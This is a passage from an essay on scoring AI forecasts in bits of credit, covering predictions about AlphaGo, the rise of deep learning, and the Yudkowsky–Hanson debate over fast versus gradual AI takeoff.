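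AlphaGo can also be compared with the trend in earlier Go programs. Looking back in 2021, Christiano estimated that programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. He initially placed the best programs of 2012 five to seven stones below the best humans. At that rate, programs would have caught up between 2017 and 2019, so AlphaGo was only one to three years early. He soon conceded that he had understated the distance to Lee. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had looked back and found a unit that made events seem predictable. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014. That answers the objection for the slope of the line, but the size of the gap still came partly from DeepMind's later measurements.

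### January 2016

Metaculus opened the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) on 22 December 2015. The public did not yet know that AlphaGo had beaten a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, five games to none in October. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program in *AlphaGo* on 27 January. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the community's forecast rose from 30% before the Fan Hui news to 90% afterwards. It stayed below 100% because people disagreed about whether that match was official enough to count.

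A forecaster could earn up to 1.74 bits on this question before the announcement, but no more than 0.15 afterwards. The crowd finished at 90% and the answer was yes, but Metaculus gives it a Baseline score of −4.4, slightly worse than if it had said 50% throughout. That is roughly what one would expect from a crowd that spent about half of the question's ten weeks near 30%.

However, a forecast of 30% for a single year is not very sceptical. If the chance stayed at 30% every year, the event would more likely than not happen within two years. The Metaculus users may have expected a win much sooner than Coulom and Bostrom had in 2014, but their question was easier because a win against any ranked professional would count.

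Go players expected progress to take longer. *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, a *Nature* article from the day of the announcement that *Scientific American* republished, quotes Toby Manning, who refereed the match against Fan. He had expected Fan to win, and said Go players felt that professional-level programs were "another 10 years or so" away. Schaeffer, whose 2014 article had said "eventually", now thought a program might beat the top humans "within a year or two", but would still have bet on Lee Sedol in March. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation, who had heard more about the program than most, gave each side a 50% chance.

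### The eve of the match

On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, Good Judgment Open's crowd gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning the match, and Metaculus gave it 64%. Both forecasts had been fairly stable for weeks, so anyone who said AlphaGo would probably win was repeating the platforms' consensus.

The most visible number today is the final crowd forecast of 98% on Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), which drew 571 forecasters. But the question stayed open until 12 March, when AlphaGo had won two games and needed only one more. A scorer who took 98% as the consensus before the match would penalize people who had been more confident than the crowd was at the time.

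Go players leaned towards Lee. Lynn reports that the top professionals, Lee included, had expected an overwhelming human victory. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), a poll on a Go forum, has 80 votes for Lee, 23 for AlphaGo and 10 for "too close to call". AlphaGo's 20% is a share of voters, like the 27% in Michie's survey. If everyone who picked a side thought it more likely to win, and those who chose "too close to call" meant 50%, their average probability of an AlphaGo win could have been anywhere from 15% to 60%. One voter recalled in *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* (2017) that he had chosen "too close to call" because the poll had no option for having too little information.

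Some of those votes may have come after the match. When it ended, a forum member congratulated the seven people who had predicted a 4–1 win for AlphaGo, yet the poll now shows 12 votes for that score. If five people voted late, AlphaGo's share beforehand was 17%. The change is small, but a scorer still needs to know when a poll closed as well as when it opened.

After two games, opinion swung too far toward AlphaGo. Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* shows a community forecast of 25%. Lee won the fourth game, so someone who had been sure he would win at least one of the three could have earned two bits by disagreeing with the crowd.

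### Who said 20%?

In a September 2021 conversation with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky recalled that "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee. He said he hadn't disagreed at the time and had bet with them, but had grown nervous as the match approached and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet. He took the episode as evidence that superforecasters can fail badly on AI.

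A reader of the published conversation looked up the two platforms, found the 65% and 64%, and called the statement false. Another reader added that if superforecasters had been right about AlphaGo and Yudkowsky wrong, people should trust them more and him less. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could forecast on either platform, and that he remembered superforecasters in particular being around 20%. He said he would be surprised if his memory were that bad, because he had bet his own money and advised others to do the same. As an example, he linked to a comment on Good Judgment Open that he thought he might have read at the time.

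In that comment thread on Good Judgment Open, another user addressed the forecaster as a superforecaster. He started at 10% and went down to 5%, and he reasoned carefully. Fan held the second professional grade and Lee the ninth, and Fan would have been lucky to win one game in ten against Lee. Chess programs had needed nine years to get from their first win over an International Master to beating Garry Kasparov, so five months looked far too short. A second forecaster with superforecaster status gave 8% and knew that the crowd disagreed. He told the same questioner that part of his 8% was "playing the game", so his real doubts may have been milder.

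The platform records show that the crowds favoured AlphaGo, and the comments show that at least two superforecasters thought it would almost certainly lose. We still don't know the typical superforecaster's view. Two people who explained themselves at length are a poor sample, and neither forecast 20%. But 571 forecasters could have a median of 65% even if the superforecasters among them had a median of 20%. Good Judgment Open could settle the question by publishing the superforecasters' median forecast from 8 March.

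The answer matters less for Yudkowsky's own record than the dispute suggests. If he shared a 20% forecast, he scores zero against superforecasters who were also at 20%, and −1.70 bits against Good Judgment Open's crowd. He gains nothing in either case, which he acknowledged when he said he had bet with them and updated afterwards.

The score for a forecast that AlphaGo would win depends heavily on the reference it is compared with. The table shows what the same 80% forecast would score at different times and against different groups.

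| When | Reference | Question | Probability | Credit for saying 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 | "About a decade", as converted above | Beats the champion within two years (counting Lee) | 2–13% | +2.6 to +5.1 bits |
| Early January 2016 | Metaculus users | Beats a professional in 2016 | 30% | +1.42 |
| February 2016 | Metaculus users | Same | 90% | −0.17 |
| 8 March 2016 | Good Judgment Open users | Beats Lee | 65% | +0.30 |
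| 8 March 2016 | Metaculus users | Beats Lee | 64% | +0.32 |
| Before the match | Superforecasters, as Yudkowsky recalled | Beats Lee | 20% | +2.00 |
| 12 March 2016 | Good Judgment Open users, after two games | Beats Lee | 98% | −0.29 |

Anyone who says that a forecaster "called AlphaGo" should give the date of the forecast. In March 2016, giving AlphaGo an 80% chance of winning was slightly bolder than what most platform users thought. The same forecast in 2014 would have been extraordinary and would have needed an unusually strong reason.

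### Being surprising and being foreseen

People often argue that because AlphaGo surprised everyone, some particular person was right about AI. The evidence for surprise is good, at least up to January 2016. Manning expected Fan to win, the Metaculus forecast tripled, and on the day of the announcement Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the result, unlike Deep Blue's win at chess, was a sign that advanced AI might arrive soon. He wrote this before anyone knew how the Lee match would end, so it is much better evidence of surprise than a recollection from 2021.

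But the size of the surprise only determines how much credit a forecaster could earn. To earn any, a person must have said beforehand that a program would win soon. In 2021, Yudkowsky used AlphaGo as an example of the abrupt progress that gradualists fail to expect. Even if he is right about them, he hadn't predicted the win either. A worldview that allows for sudden jumps may deserve a little credit for giving this one a higher probability, but only if someone who held that view had stated such a probability beforehand.

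The same test applies to people who say the result was predictable. Christiano argued that AlphaGo had been "quite easy to see coming" after an earlier paper on neural networks that play Go, and said that people had discussed this extensively at the time. Yudkowsky asked whether he was on record as having said so. Christiano offered to search his old comments, and Yudkowsky said that such a prediction would be the impressive feat. They agreed, in effect, that a prediction recorded in advance would count, and a 2015 comment with a rough probability would have earned Christiano more credit than any later argument about trends.

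### Can Hassabis take credit for predicting his own success?

Yudkowsky credited Hassabis with predicting that he could take the field of Go "and taking it". Hassabis ran the laboratory that built the program, so he had inside information and could make his prediction come true. By January 2016 his team had known for three months that AlphaGo could beat a professional. Any difference between his confidence that month and the 30% on Metaculus would mostly reflect who had seen the games.

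His belief before the program existed is more interesting. He could decide whether DeepMind would attempt Go, but he had to guess whether neural networks would be good enough at it. An outsider in 2014 had to guess about both. Suppose an outsider gave a 20% chance that a rich laboratory would make a serious attempt soon, a 50% chance of success if one did, and a 2% chance of success otherwise. The outsider's overall probability of success would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 12%.

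If Hassabis privately gave himself 80%, he would score 2.8 bits against the outsider's 12%. But he already knew the attempt would happen, so the fair comparison is with the outsider's 50% for success given a serious attempt. He scores 0.7 bits against that forecast, and the other 2.1 bits come from knowing his own plans. These numbers are invented, but the same method can split any founder's score, provided someone asks critics how likely success would be given a serious attempt. Reporters seldom ask this. Coulom told *Wired* when he thought a machine would win, but nobody seems to have asked him what would happen if Google paid for the attempt.

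Someone in Hassabis's position is best compared with people who knew about the project and its resources but had less reason to believe in it, such as colleagues who preferred to work on something else. Comparing him with his own team would be a harder test, though its members had chosen to join. In the *Nature* article, David Silver, a DeepMind researcher on the project, said they would be "very disappointed if we lose", but also that "anything is possible". If Hassabis was equally confident by then, he gets no credit relative to Silver, even if both were far ahead of the Go world.

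Even 0.7 bits would understate what Hassabis did, since he also found the people, chose the method and paid for years of work. Those achievements in research and management deserve more admiration than a good forecast. They are also a reason to take him seriously about what his own laboratory can do next. They are weaker support for his forecasts about other laboratories or when AI will transform the economy, because he can't make those forecasts come true himself. To measure his judgment about his own projects, a scorer would have to count every ambitious goal he set, including the ones DeepMind missed or quietly dropped.

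Outsiders can also learn from what insiders do. On Good Judgment Open, the user who questioned the two sceptical superforecasters pointed out that DeepMind had offered a million-dollar prize and scheduled the match for March, when it could have taken longer to improve the program. He doubted that DeepMind would do this if it thought its chances were 5%. The forecaster at 5% replied that he didn't want to read too much into DeepMind's actions. The prize alone was weak evidence, because the publicity might have been worth a million dollars even if DeepMind lost, but the early date was a real clue. An outsider who raised their forecast because of the date was using information the rest of the crowd also had, and deserves credit for any bits gained by doing so.

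## Deep learning: crediting claims that carried no probability

AlphaGo's chances are on record at two forecasting platforms. Deep learning has no comparable record from before its success, and almost everyone who foresaw that success did so in words. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the connections until the network gives good answers. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. When Yudkowsky credited Hassabis with predicting "that deep learning would work at all", he ran together at least three claims:

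- **Perception:** neural networks would beat other methods at recognising images and speech. This was only bold before 2012.
- **General AI:** neural networks would lead to machines with human-level abilities of every kind.
- **Scaling:** language models would keep improving as developers made them bigger. The important period is 2018 to 2020.

People could be right about one of these and wrong about another, so each needs its own date and its own reference.

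### Who wrote what, and when

In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto published a way to train deep networks and used it to read handwritten digits better than the leading rival methods. The next year, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun argued in a book chapter that deep networks could potentially handle the complex tasks AI requires, and that the shallower methods then popular would struggle with them. Both publications are good written evidence for the perception claim, but neither gives a deadline.

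Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, made the clearest early forecast of general AI. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that his probability for the arrival of human-level AI followed a log-normal curve, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. In a short comment in *Nature* in February 2012, Hassabis urged AI researchers to borrow the brain's algorithms, but he did not go as far as predicting that deep learning would work. The company he built is stronger evidence for crediting him.

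Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's who later co-founded OpenAI, told a conference in 2014 that a very big network trained on a big dataset was guaranteed to succeed. In May 2018 Amodei and a colleague at OpenAI reported that the computing power behind the largest training runs was doubling every few months, and advised people to prepare for systems far beyond those of the day. In January 2020 Amodei and other colleagues published curves showing that language models improved smoothly with size, and wrote that they expected larger ones to do better. The independent writer Gwern Branwen published his essay on the "scaling hypothesis" that May, just after OpenAI released its GPT-3 paper, so he can get credit only for predicting what came after GPT-3.

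The doubters also left records. In *Logical vs. Analogical* (1991), Minsky called purely connectionist networks (neural networks without symbolic reasoning) "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well", though he thought purely symbolic systems were deficient too. In August 2019 AI Impacts published *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of published arguments that AI wouldn't reach human level without qualitatively new ideas. The list shows that informed people held this view at the time, but it includes only one side, so we can't use it to estimate how common the view was.

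LeCun was right about perception, but in October 2020 he compared building intelligent machines by scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to go to the moon. He was doubting that scaling would lead to general AI. Someone could share that doubt and still expect larger language models to keep getting better, just as aeroplanes can keep setting altitude records.

### What the field believed around 2012

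The best numbers come from Müller and Bostrom, who asked respondents which research approaches "might contribute the most" to high-level machine intelligence and let them select as many of 17 options as they liked.

| Rank of 17 | Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| 2 (tie) | Architectures that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| 2 (tie) | Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
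| 4 | Neural networks | 39.6% |
| 5 | Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| 6 | Large datasets | 35.5% |
| 8 | Methods nobody knew yet | 32.5% |
| 12 | Logic-based AI | 21.3% |
| 17 | Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

Neural networks came fourth, well ahead of logic. This is hard to reconcile with the story that nearly everyone had dismissed them, at least as a contributor to general AI. But 39.6% is the share of respondents who ticked neural networks, and it is even less closely related to a probability than the figures in Michie's survey. The percentages for all 17 options add up to 473.5%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five options. Neural networks received only 8.4% of all ticks.

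The approach that eventually worked combined neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. Between 35% and 40% of respondents ticked each of these. From the published totals, the share who ticked all three could be anywhere from zero to 35.5%. Müller and Bostrom themselves said the particular options on the list were "not of much significance". The 170 responses included 107 from computer scientists and 20 from philosophers, according to the results page on the PT-AI conference site.

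The survey's timing is also a problem, because every respondent answered after Hinton's team had won ImageNet, an annual competition in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The team won in October 2012, and Müller and Bostrom sent out their questions between November 2012 and May 2013. The winning network's top five guesses missed the correct answer for about 15% of the photographs, compared with about 26% for both the runner-up and the previous year's winner. Some respondents may not have heard of the result. Müller and Bostrom questioned one group in November and another the following May, and found no significant differences between the groups on neural networks, so the news probably hadn't moved opinion much in between. However, with 43 replies from the first group and 29 from the second, they could have missed a moderate shift.

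The evidence for the perception claim before October 2012 is patchier. LeCun withdrew a paper from a leading computer-vision conference early that year after reviewers gave it very low scores, although by his account his network had beaten its rivals on standard tests. He complained to the organisers in writing at the time, so his letter is better evidence than an account given after his approach had succeeded, but it is still one author's view of his own reviewers. Speech researchers had turned to deep networks sooner. In 2012 groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM joined Hinton's in reporting that deep networks beat the older methods, so a scorer who used vision researchers' views as the reference for speech would give too much credit.

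The funding record suggests that deep learning was a minority view with respectable backing. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a programme led by Hinton in 2004, and the US defence research agency DARPA opened one called Deep Learning in 2009. Neither decision implies that the funder thought success was likely, because a funder may reasonably back an idea with a 10% chance of success if success would be valuable enough.

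Reactions to the ImageNet result suggest that it surprised people and that some changed course quickly. Within about six months, Google bought the small company that Hinton had formed with his two students. But the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in November 2012 that Hinton had built a better ladder, and that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get anyone to the moon. Marcus conceded much of the claim about perception but doubted the one about general AI.

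Later stories of rejection deserve less weight than any of this. Papert (1988), who had co-written a famous critique of early neural networks with Minsky, complained about his role in the field's standard history, which he called a "romantic story" and likened to a fairy tale. He thought the story added to the excitement about neural networks. He had his own reputation to protect, though, and admitted that he wasn't neutral. Recollections also conflict. Gwern recalled in 2023 that nearly everyone had found neural networks astonishingly unimpressive in 2008. Another participant in the same discussion remembered a 2007 lecture by Hinton as the first qualitative leap in decades.

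### Putting bounds on a verbal claim

Since neither the forecaster nor the field stated a probability, the scorer has to work with two ranges. The forecaster's words give a range for p, and the records of the time give a range for q, the reference. If the event happened, the limits on the credit are:

Lowest credit = log₂(lowest p / highest q)

Highest credit = log₂(highest p / lowest q)

Suppose a forecaster called an event "likely", which a scorer reads as 55% to 80%, and the records support a consensus of 20% to 40%. If the event happened, the forecaster's credit is between log₂(55/40), or +0.46 bits, and log₂(80/20), or +2 bits. The exact score is unknown, but the forecaster beat the consensus anywhere in those ranges. If the event didn't happen, the same calculation with the probabilities of "no" gives between −2 and −0.42 bits.

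The width of the result is the sum of the two uncertainties. Here the word "likely" contributes log₂(80/55), or 0.54 bits, and the consensus contributes log₂(40/20), or 1 bit. A better record of what other people thought would therefore narrow the result more than a more precise reading of "likely" would.

These ranges are plausible first estimates for Bengio and LeCun if the claim is that deep networks would become the standard method in computer vision within ten years of their chapter. But they wrote that deep networks had "the potential", which is weaker than "likely". If that phrase allows anything from 30% to 80%, the lower limit of their score falls to log₂(30/40), or −0.42 bits. The range then includes zero, so we can't tell from the chapter alone whether they beat the consensus. LeCun had been building such networks since the 1980s, which suggests confidence but doesn't prove that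 he thought success more likely than not, since a researcher can sensibly spend a career on a 20% chance of something important.

The claim about scaling in early 2020 has a similar problem for a different reason. "We expect" suggests a probability of perhaps 80% to 95%. But plenty of informed people would have agreed that a much larger model would predict text better, including many who doubted that it would ever reason. If the consensus was between 50% and 80%, the credit runs from zero to +0.93 bits. The bolder claim, that scaling alone would produce human-level AI, would have been worth far more, but Amodei and his colleagues didn't make it in that paper, and people still dispute whether it is true. The OpenAI team could also build the larger model themselves, an advantage like the one Hassabis had with AlphaGo.

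Legg's forecast is easier to score because he described a probability curve. If the curve starts at the end of 2011, it puts about 70% on human-level AI arriving by the end of 2030. Interpolating linearly between the 10% and 50% dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey gives 28% for all respondents together and 19% for the most-cited researchers. Against the survey, Legg will gain 1.3 to 1.9 bits if human-level AI arrives by then and lose 1.3 to 1.4 if it doesn't. These figures are approximate because the survey came about a year after his post and used its own definition of human-level AI. A good score would support his dates more than his reasons. Gwern, who thinks Legg got the timing of deep learning right when almost nobody else did, points out that about half of Legg's confidence came from discoveries in neuroscience that today's leading systems hardly use.

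Some claims are too vague to score. Almost nothing could have disproved "Neural networks have great promise", since a believer could have said in 2012, or in 2040, that the promise remained. Everybody should give a probability of about 100% to a claim that can't fail, so nobody earns any bits for making one. A scorer should write down what would have counted as failure before setting a range for p, and leave the claim unscored if nothing would have.

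### Did Yudkowsky doubt neural networks or fear them?

Yudkowsky wrote a lot about neural networks in 2007 and 2008, and people still argue about what he meant. Many of his critics think he said neural networks wouldn't work, while many of his defenders think he said they would be unsafe because nobody would understand them.

Yudkowsky's critics can start with a blog post from October 2007, in which he mocked outsiders for treating neural networks as the revolutionary new idea in AI. He wrote that people had been saying so for three decades, with "still no general intelligence". In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, which MinibearRex (2012), who reposted his old essays in order, dates to 17 November 2008, he wrote that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years. He added in a comment that he was "no fan of neurons". In *Failure By Analogy*, from the same series, he compared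 the resemblance between an artificial network and a brain to that between a voodoo doll and its victim. He also asked why anyone should think that large amounts of computing power had anything to do with intelligence.

His most specific statement came three weeks later, in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), written during his debate with Hanson. He listed five proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it. He said two of the five would eventually work given enough resources, copying a brain in detail and evolving an AI by simulated natural selection, but he didn't say this of the supercomputer. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that they suspected AI was "primarily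 a software problem which will require new insight".

Some of his writing also supports his defenders. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* he said that the 30 years of failure didn't support any particular conclusion, and that the standard training method for neural networks worked well on a wide class of problems. He was much harsher about logic-based AI, which he thought would not reach general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. *Failure By Analogy* criticizes a bad argument for neural networks, but the argument's conclusion could still be true. When a man told him that neural networks solve problems in ways nobody understands, he replied that not knowing how your AI works "is bad", but he didn't deny that the networks solve problems.

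The strongest text for the defenders is a book chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). Yudkowsky wrote there that neural networks had grown more powerful over decades but were opaque. His "nightmare scenario" was a world with a catalogue of powerful, publicly available techniques that combined to produce unsafe AI, so he can't have thought this impossible. A Korean translation of the chapter follows a draft dated August 2006, so the worry may be older than the jokes. But opacity wasn't his settled objection either. In November 2008 he called a neural network "more analyzable" than a logic program, because more of its thinking happened where he could look at it.

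Both sides are partly right, because they have different claims in mind. Yudkowsky said little about whether neural networks would become the best method for perception, and granted that they were useful. He thought they would be dangerous if they reached general intelligence, but he clearly doubted that anyone would reach general intelligence by scaling them up without a theory of intelligence.

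Some defenders add that Yudkowsky might have foreseen the success of neural networks and kept quiet so as not to encourage dangerous research. If so, he could have published a hashed prediction, a scrambled version that reveals nothing until its author releases the original text. Forecasters can't earn credit for predictions that nobody can check. Whether they should lose credit for staying silent depends on the scoring rule, and the simplest rule is to give a silent forecaster the consensus probability and a score of zero. Yudkowsky could have avoided the subject, but he put his doubts in writing, so they count.

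His view changed slowly, even after AlphaGo. In 2021 he allowed that AI might still use something close to current neural networks if the world ended in 2025, but he expected a new approach to replace them if the world lasted three more decades. In a 2023 interview he said he had made a mistaken prediction when he doubted that deep learning would get from early successes like AlphaGo to general intelligence.

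### Should a shared doubt count against him?

The bounding method can show how much this doubt affects Yudkowsky's score. One example is the claim, which came true, that by 2025 the most general AI systems would be large neural networks that even their builders couldn't fully explain. Yudkowsky's writing from 2008 suggests a probability of perhaps 5% to 30%. The survey's ticks give rough limits of 8% and 40% for the field, although the survey came four years later and asked something slightly different. His score against the field is therefore between log₂(5/40), or −3 bits, and log₂(30/8), or +1.9 bits. That range includes zero, so these records don't show whether he did better or worse than his contemporaries.

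He did worse than the people who were betting on neural networks. If they gave the same outcome a probability of 55% to 80%, his score against them is between −4 and −0.87 bits. His outcome score is also poor, with a squared error between 0.49 and 0.90. His doubt is no evidence that he was a worse forecaster than most AI researchers of 2008, but nor is it a reason to trust him over them.

His warning about opacity came true, since researchers still can't explain in detail how large networks produce their answers. He gets very little credit for it because the opacity was common knowledge. Even the man in his anecdote, who had no technical background, knew that nobody understood how neural networks solved problems. If informed people would have given an 80% probability to the networks staying opaque, he could score at most 0.32 bits.

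Fewer people shared the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's doubt, and the critics have a better case against it. He compared building AI without a theory of intelligence to building a flying machine when all one knows about flight is that birds somehow do it. He wrote that an inventor needs a concept of aerodynamic lift. One critic replied that the Montgolfier brothers built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke, not heat, made it rise. A defender answered that in deep learning the training procedure does most of the building and needs enormous amounts of data and computing power to do it, which fits the idea that building without understanding is hard. That is a fair point about the resources required, but Yudkowsky had presented understanding as close to a requirement, and developers got much further without it than he expected. Many people who doubted neural networks in 2008 were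 only judging them by their results so far, and could change their minds when the results improved. Yudkowsky's doubt came from a general view of how people would have to build AI, so the fact that it was wrong is also a reason to have less confidence in other predictions he drew from that view.

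## The Yudkowsky-Hanson takeoff debate: scoring against a rival

Yudkowsky argued for this view of AI at greatest length in his debate with Hanson, and later claimed to have come off better. They began in 2008 with posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, debated in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, and kept publishing summaries of their positions until 2013. The collected text is about 700 pages long. It contains few clear predictions, but both men addressed the same questions, so each can serve as the other's reference forecaster.

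### What each man expected

Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and would make the economy grow far faster. They disagreed about whether one AI could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", where "fast" meant weeks or hours and "local" meant that a single system would become far smarter than anything else around. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for a scenario in which a small team of programmers has a few deep insights and writes an AI that can reprogram itself. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky had a stake in the question, since his institute was then hoping to build such an AI itself.

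Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on how big the jump would be. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he suggested that once the AI had nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. That is about 66 doublings, or about one every two and a half hours.

Hanson expected a whole economy of AIs and their owners to speed up together by trading tools, knowledge and components. He thought no single project would get far ahead of the others, because none could do all the work. He too forecast dramatic change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later restatement, in which he wrote that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy would probably go through a transition lasting about a decade. After that, it might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now.

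Nobody can check either forecast until a takeoff happens. But Yudkowsky and Hanson both supported their forecasts with claims about how AI develops, and there is now evidence about some of those claims.

### Who would have been more surprised?

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the LessWrong user 1a3orn searched the debate for such claims. Sticking to one document made it harder to pick only flattering or embarrassing predictions. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether the following 15 years would have been more surprising to someone who had believed Yudkowsky or to someone who had believed Hanson.

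1a3orn's method is an informal version of bits of credit. If someone gives an outcome probability p, its surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose a believer in Hanson gave an outcome 10% and a believer in Yudkowsky gave it 80%. If it happens, the first is surprised by 3.3 bits and the second by 0.3, so Yudkowsky gets 3 bits of credit with Hanson as the reference. 1a3orn assigned no numbers, and judged the size of each surprise from what the two men had written.

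Yudkowsky did better on two of the clearer items. One was Cyc, a project begun by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, whose staff enter facts about the world by hand into a huge database for a program to reason with. Hanson admired Cyc and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of this knowledge was bogus. He argued that replacing the English words in the database with random strings would make it plain that Cyc contained no knowledge of the real world. Modern language models don't use Cyc and can do far more than it can. This would have surprised someone who believed Hanson much more than someone who believed Yudkowsky, although the company behind Cyc still has customers and a stubborn defender could say that its time may yet come.

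The other item was whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in detail and running a copy on a computer. Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to arrive before AI written by programmers, and Yudkowsky expected AI to come first. AI has advanced a lot since 2008, while emulation looks as distant as it did then. 1a3orn counted this as only a small point for Yudkowsky because both men had been very unsure about dates. Yudkowsky would get little credit anyway, because Hanson thought the odds were close to even. If Hanson gave "AI first" 45% and Yudkowsky gave it 80%, Yudkowsky will gain 0.83 bits over Hanson if AI comes first.

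### Shared knowledge, shared improvements and computing power

1a3orn scored three items in Hanson's favor, two of them about whether AIs could easily share what they learned. In 2008 every AI project seemed to have its own design, and Yudkowsky inferred that AIs would find such sharing very hard. He thought even two AIs with the same design would end up with thoughts "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that most new technologies start out with many different designs and then converge, as cars did after the steam-powered ones disappeared, and that sharing would become easy once AI designs converged too.

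The designs did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on one kind, the transformer. Developers now reuse parts of trained networks for new tasks, attach vision to language models, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging the strengths of their connections. 1a3orn therefore called Hanson the clear winner. Several readers disagreed. One said that developers mostly train each new system from scratch and throw the old one away, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. Another pointed out that averaging usually requires networks that started from the same point and shared their early training. Hanson seems to have been closer to the truth, but "clear winner" is too strong when it comes to reusing and combining what networks have learned.

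Hanson has a stronger case on whether AI systems would share improvements in their methods. Yudkowsky expected improvements to one AI's code to stay with that AI, so that the benefits would compound there. In practice, an improvement to the transformer architecture helps with speech, images and text, and competing companies adopt each other's methods.

But counting these as two separate wins exaggerates Hanson's lead, because both follow largely from his forecast that designs would converge. Scores in bits can be added across questions only if each probability is conditional on the earlier outcomes. Once designs had converged and people were swapping parts of networks, even someone who shared Yudkowsky's view would have expected them to swap improvements too, so the second outcome adds few bits to Hanson's lead.

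Hanson's third item was computing power. Yudkowsky expected insight to matter much more than hardware, and roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". That fairly describes the 2012 ImageNet victory, which depended on graphics chips that let Hinton's team train a much larger network than before. By 1a3orn's account, the computing power used in training runs then doubled every six months until 2020.

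One reader objected that the algorithms deserved more of the credit. The reader argued that researchers in 2008 could have gone far on their own hardware if they had today's papers, but with today's chips they would still have had to invent the transformer. Yudkowsky has made a related point, that recent results needed so much computing power because of "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than any basic fact about computer science. Both arguments could be right about what was possible in 2008, but the item is about what someone would have expected to happen, and a believer in Yudkowsky would not have expected companies to spend a decade buying ever more chips.

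### AlphaGo Zero and the items nobody won

1a3orn found two other claims too hard to call. One was about how much AI would need the knowledge people have built up over centuries, which Hanson called "content". Hanson thought AI would need a great deal of it, while Yudkowsky thought a well enough designed AI could do without much of it, just as humans outcompeted animals that had been around for millions of years longer.

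In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It had a simpler design than earlier versions, passed the best humans after three days and became the strongest version yet. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence for his side. Centuries of human Go knowledge were supposed to be a barrier to rapid progress, he argued, but DeepMind had built a better player without using any of it. He added that Go programs had gone from well below professional level to far above it in about two years without any self-improvement.

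Hanson replied that he had never denied that AI could make quick progress on narrow tasks. The dispute was about whether one system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer scientists already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as programs that sort lists, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. He thought the complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence.

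By that standard, language models are more informative than AlphaGo Zero, but they don't clearly favor either man. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard design with lots of computing power beat many specialized programs. That supports Yudkowsky on simplicity. But the models also support Hanson on content, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and their developers carefully choose how much of it should be code or foreign languages. 1a3orn noted that a Google paper on the language model PaLM 2 credits 18 people for work on data, more than for the architecture.

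The other undecided claim was that simple designs would handle many kinds of task. Yudkowsky has said that he argued this against Hanson, pointing out that humans can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". 1a3orn searched the text of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. The nearest thing was Yudkowsky's claim that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human level, whereas Hanson expected thousands of small ones. But a few insights don't necessarily produce a simple design. Rockets, for example, rest on a few principles and are very complicated. 1a3orn was right to leave this item unscored, since otherwise Yudkowsky would get credit for a prediction known mainly from his own recollection.

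In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky explained his losing bet against AlphaGo by saying that "reality held a more extreme position than I did". He still counted the result in his favor because Hanson's position was further from what happened. Scoring against a rival works this way. If Yudkowsky had given progress like AlphaGo's a 10% chance and Hanson had given it 2%, Yudkowsky would be 2.3 bits ahead, even though he had thought it very unlikely.

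### Different judges, different winners

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, but thought a reasonable person could judge the result anything from a tie to a big win for Hanson. Yudkowsky might draw level if Cyc were given great weight, but computing power seemed more important. 1a3orn was also impressed by Hanson's method of relying on ideas from economics with a record of successful predictions and distrusting theories invented for the occasion. However, the sample is small, and Hanson's admiration for Cyc came from a lesson Lenat drew from his own earlier program.

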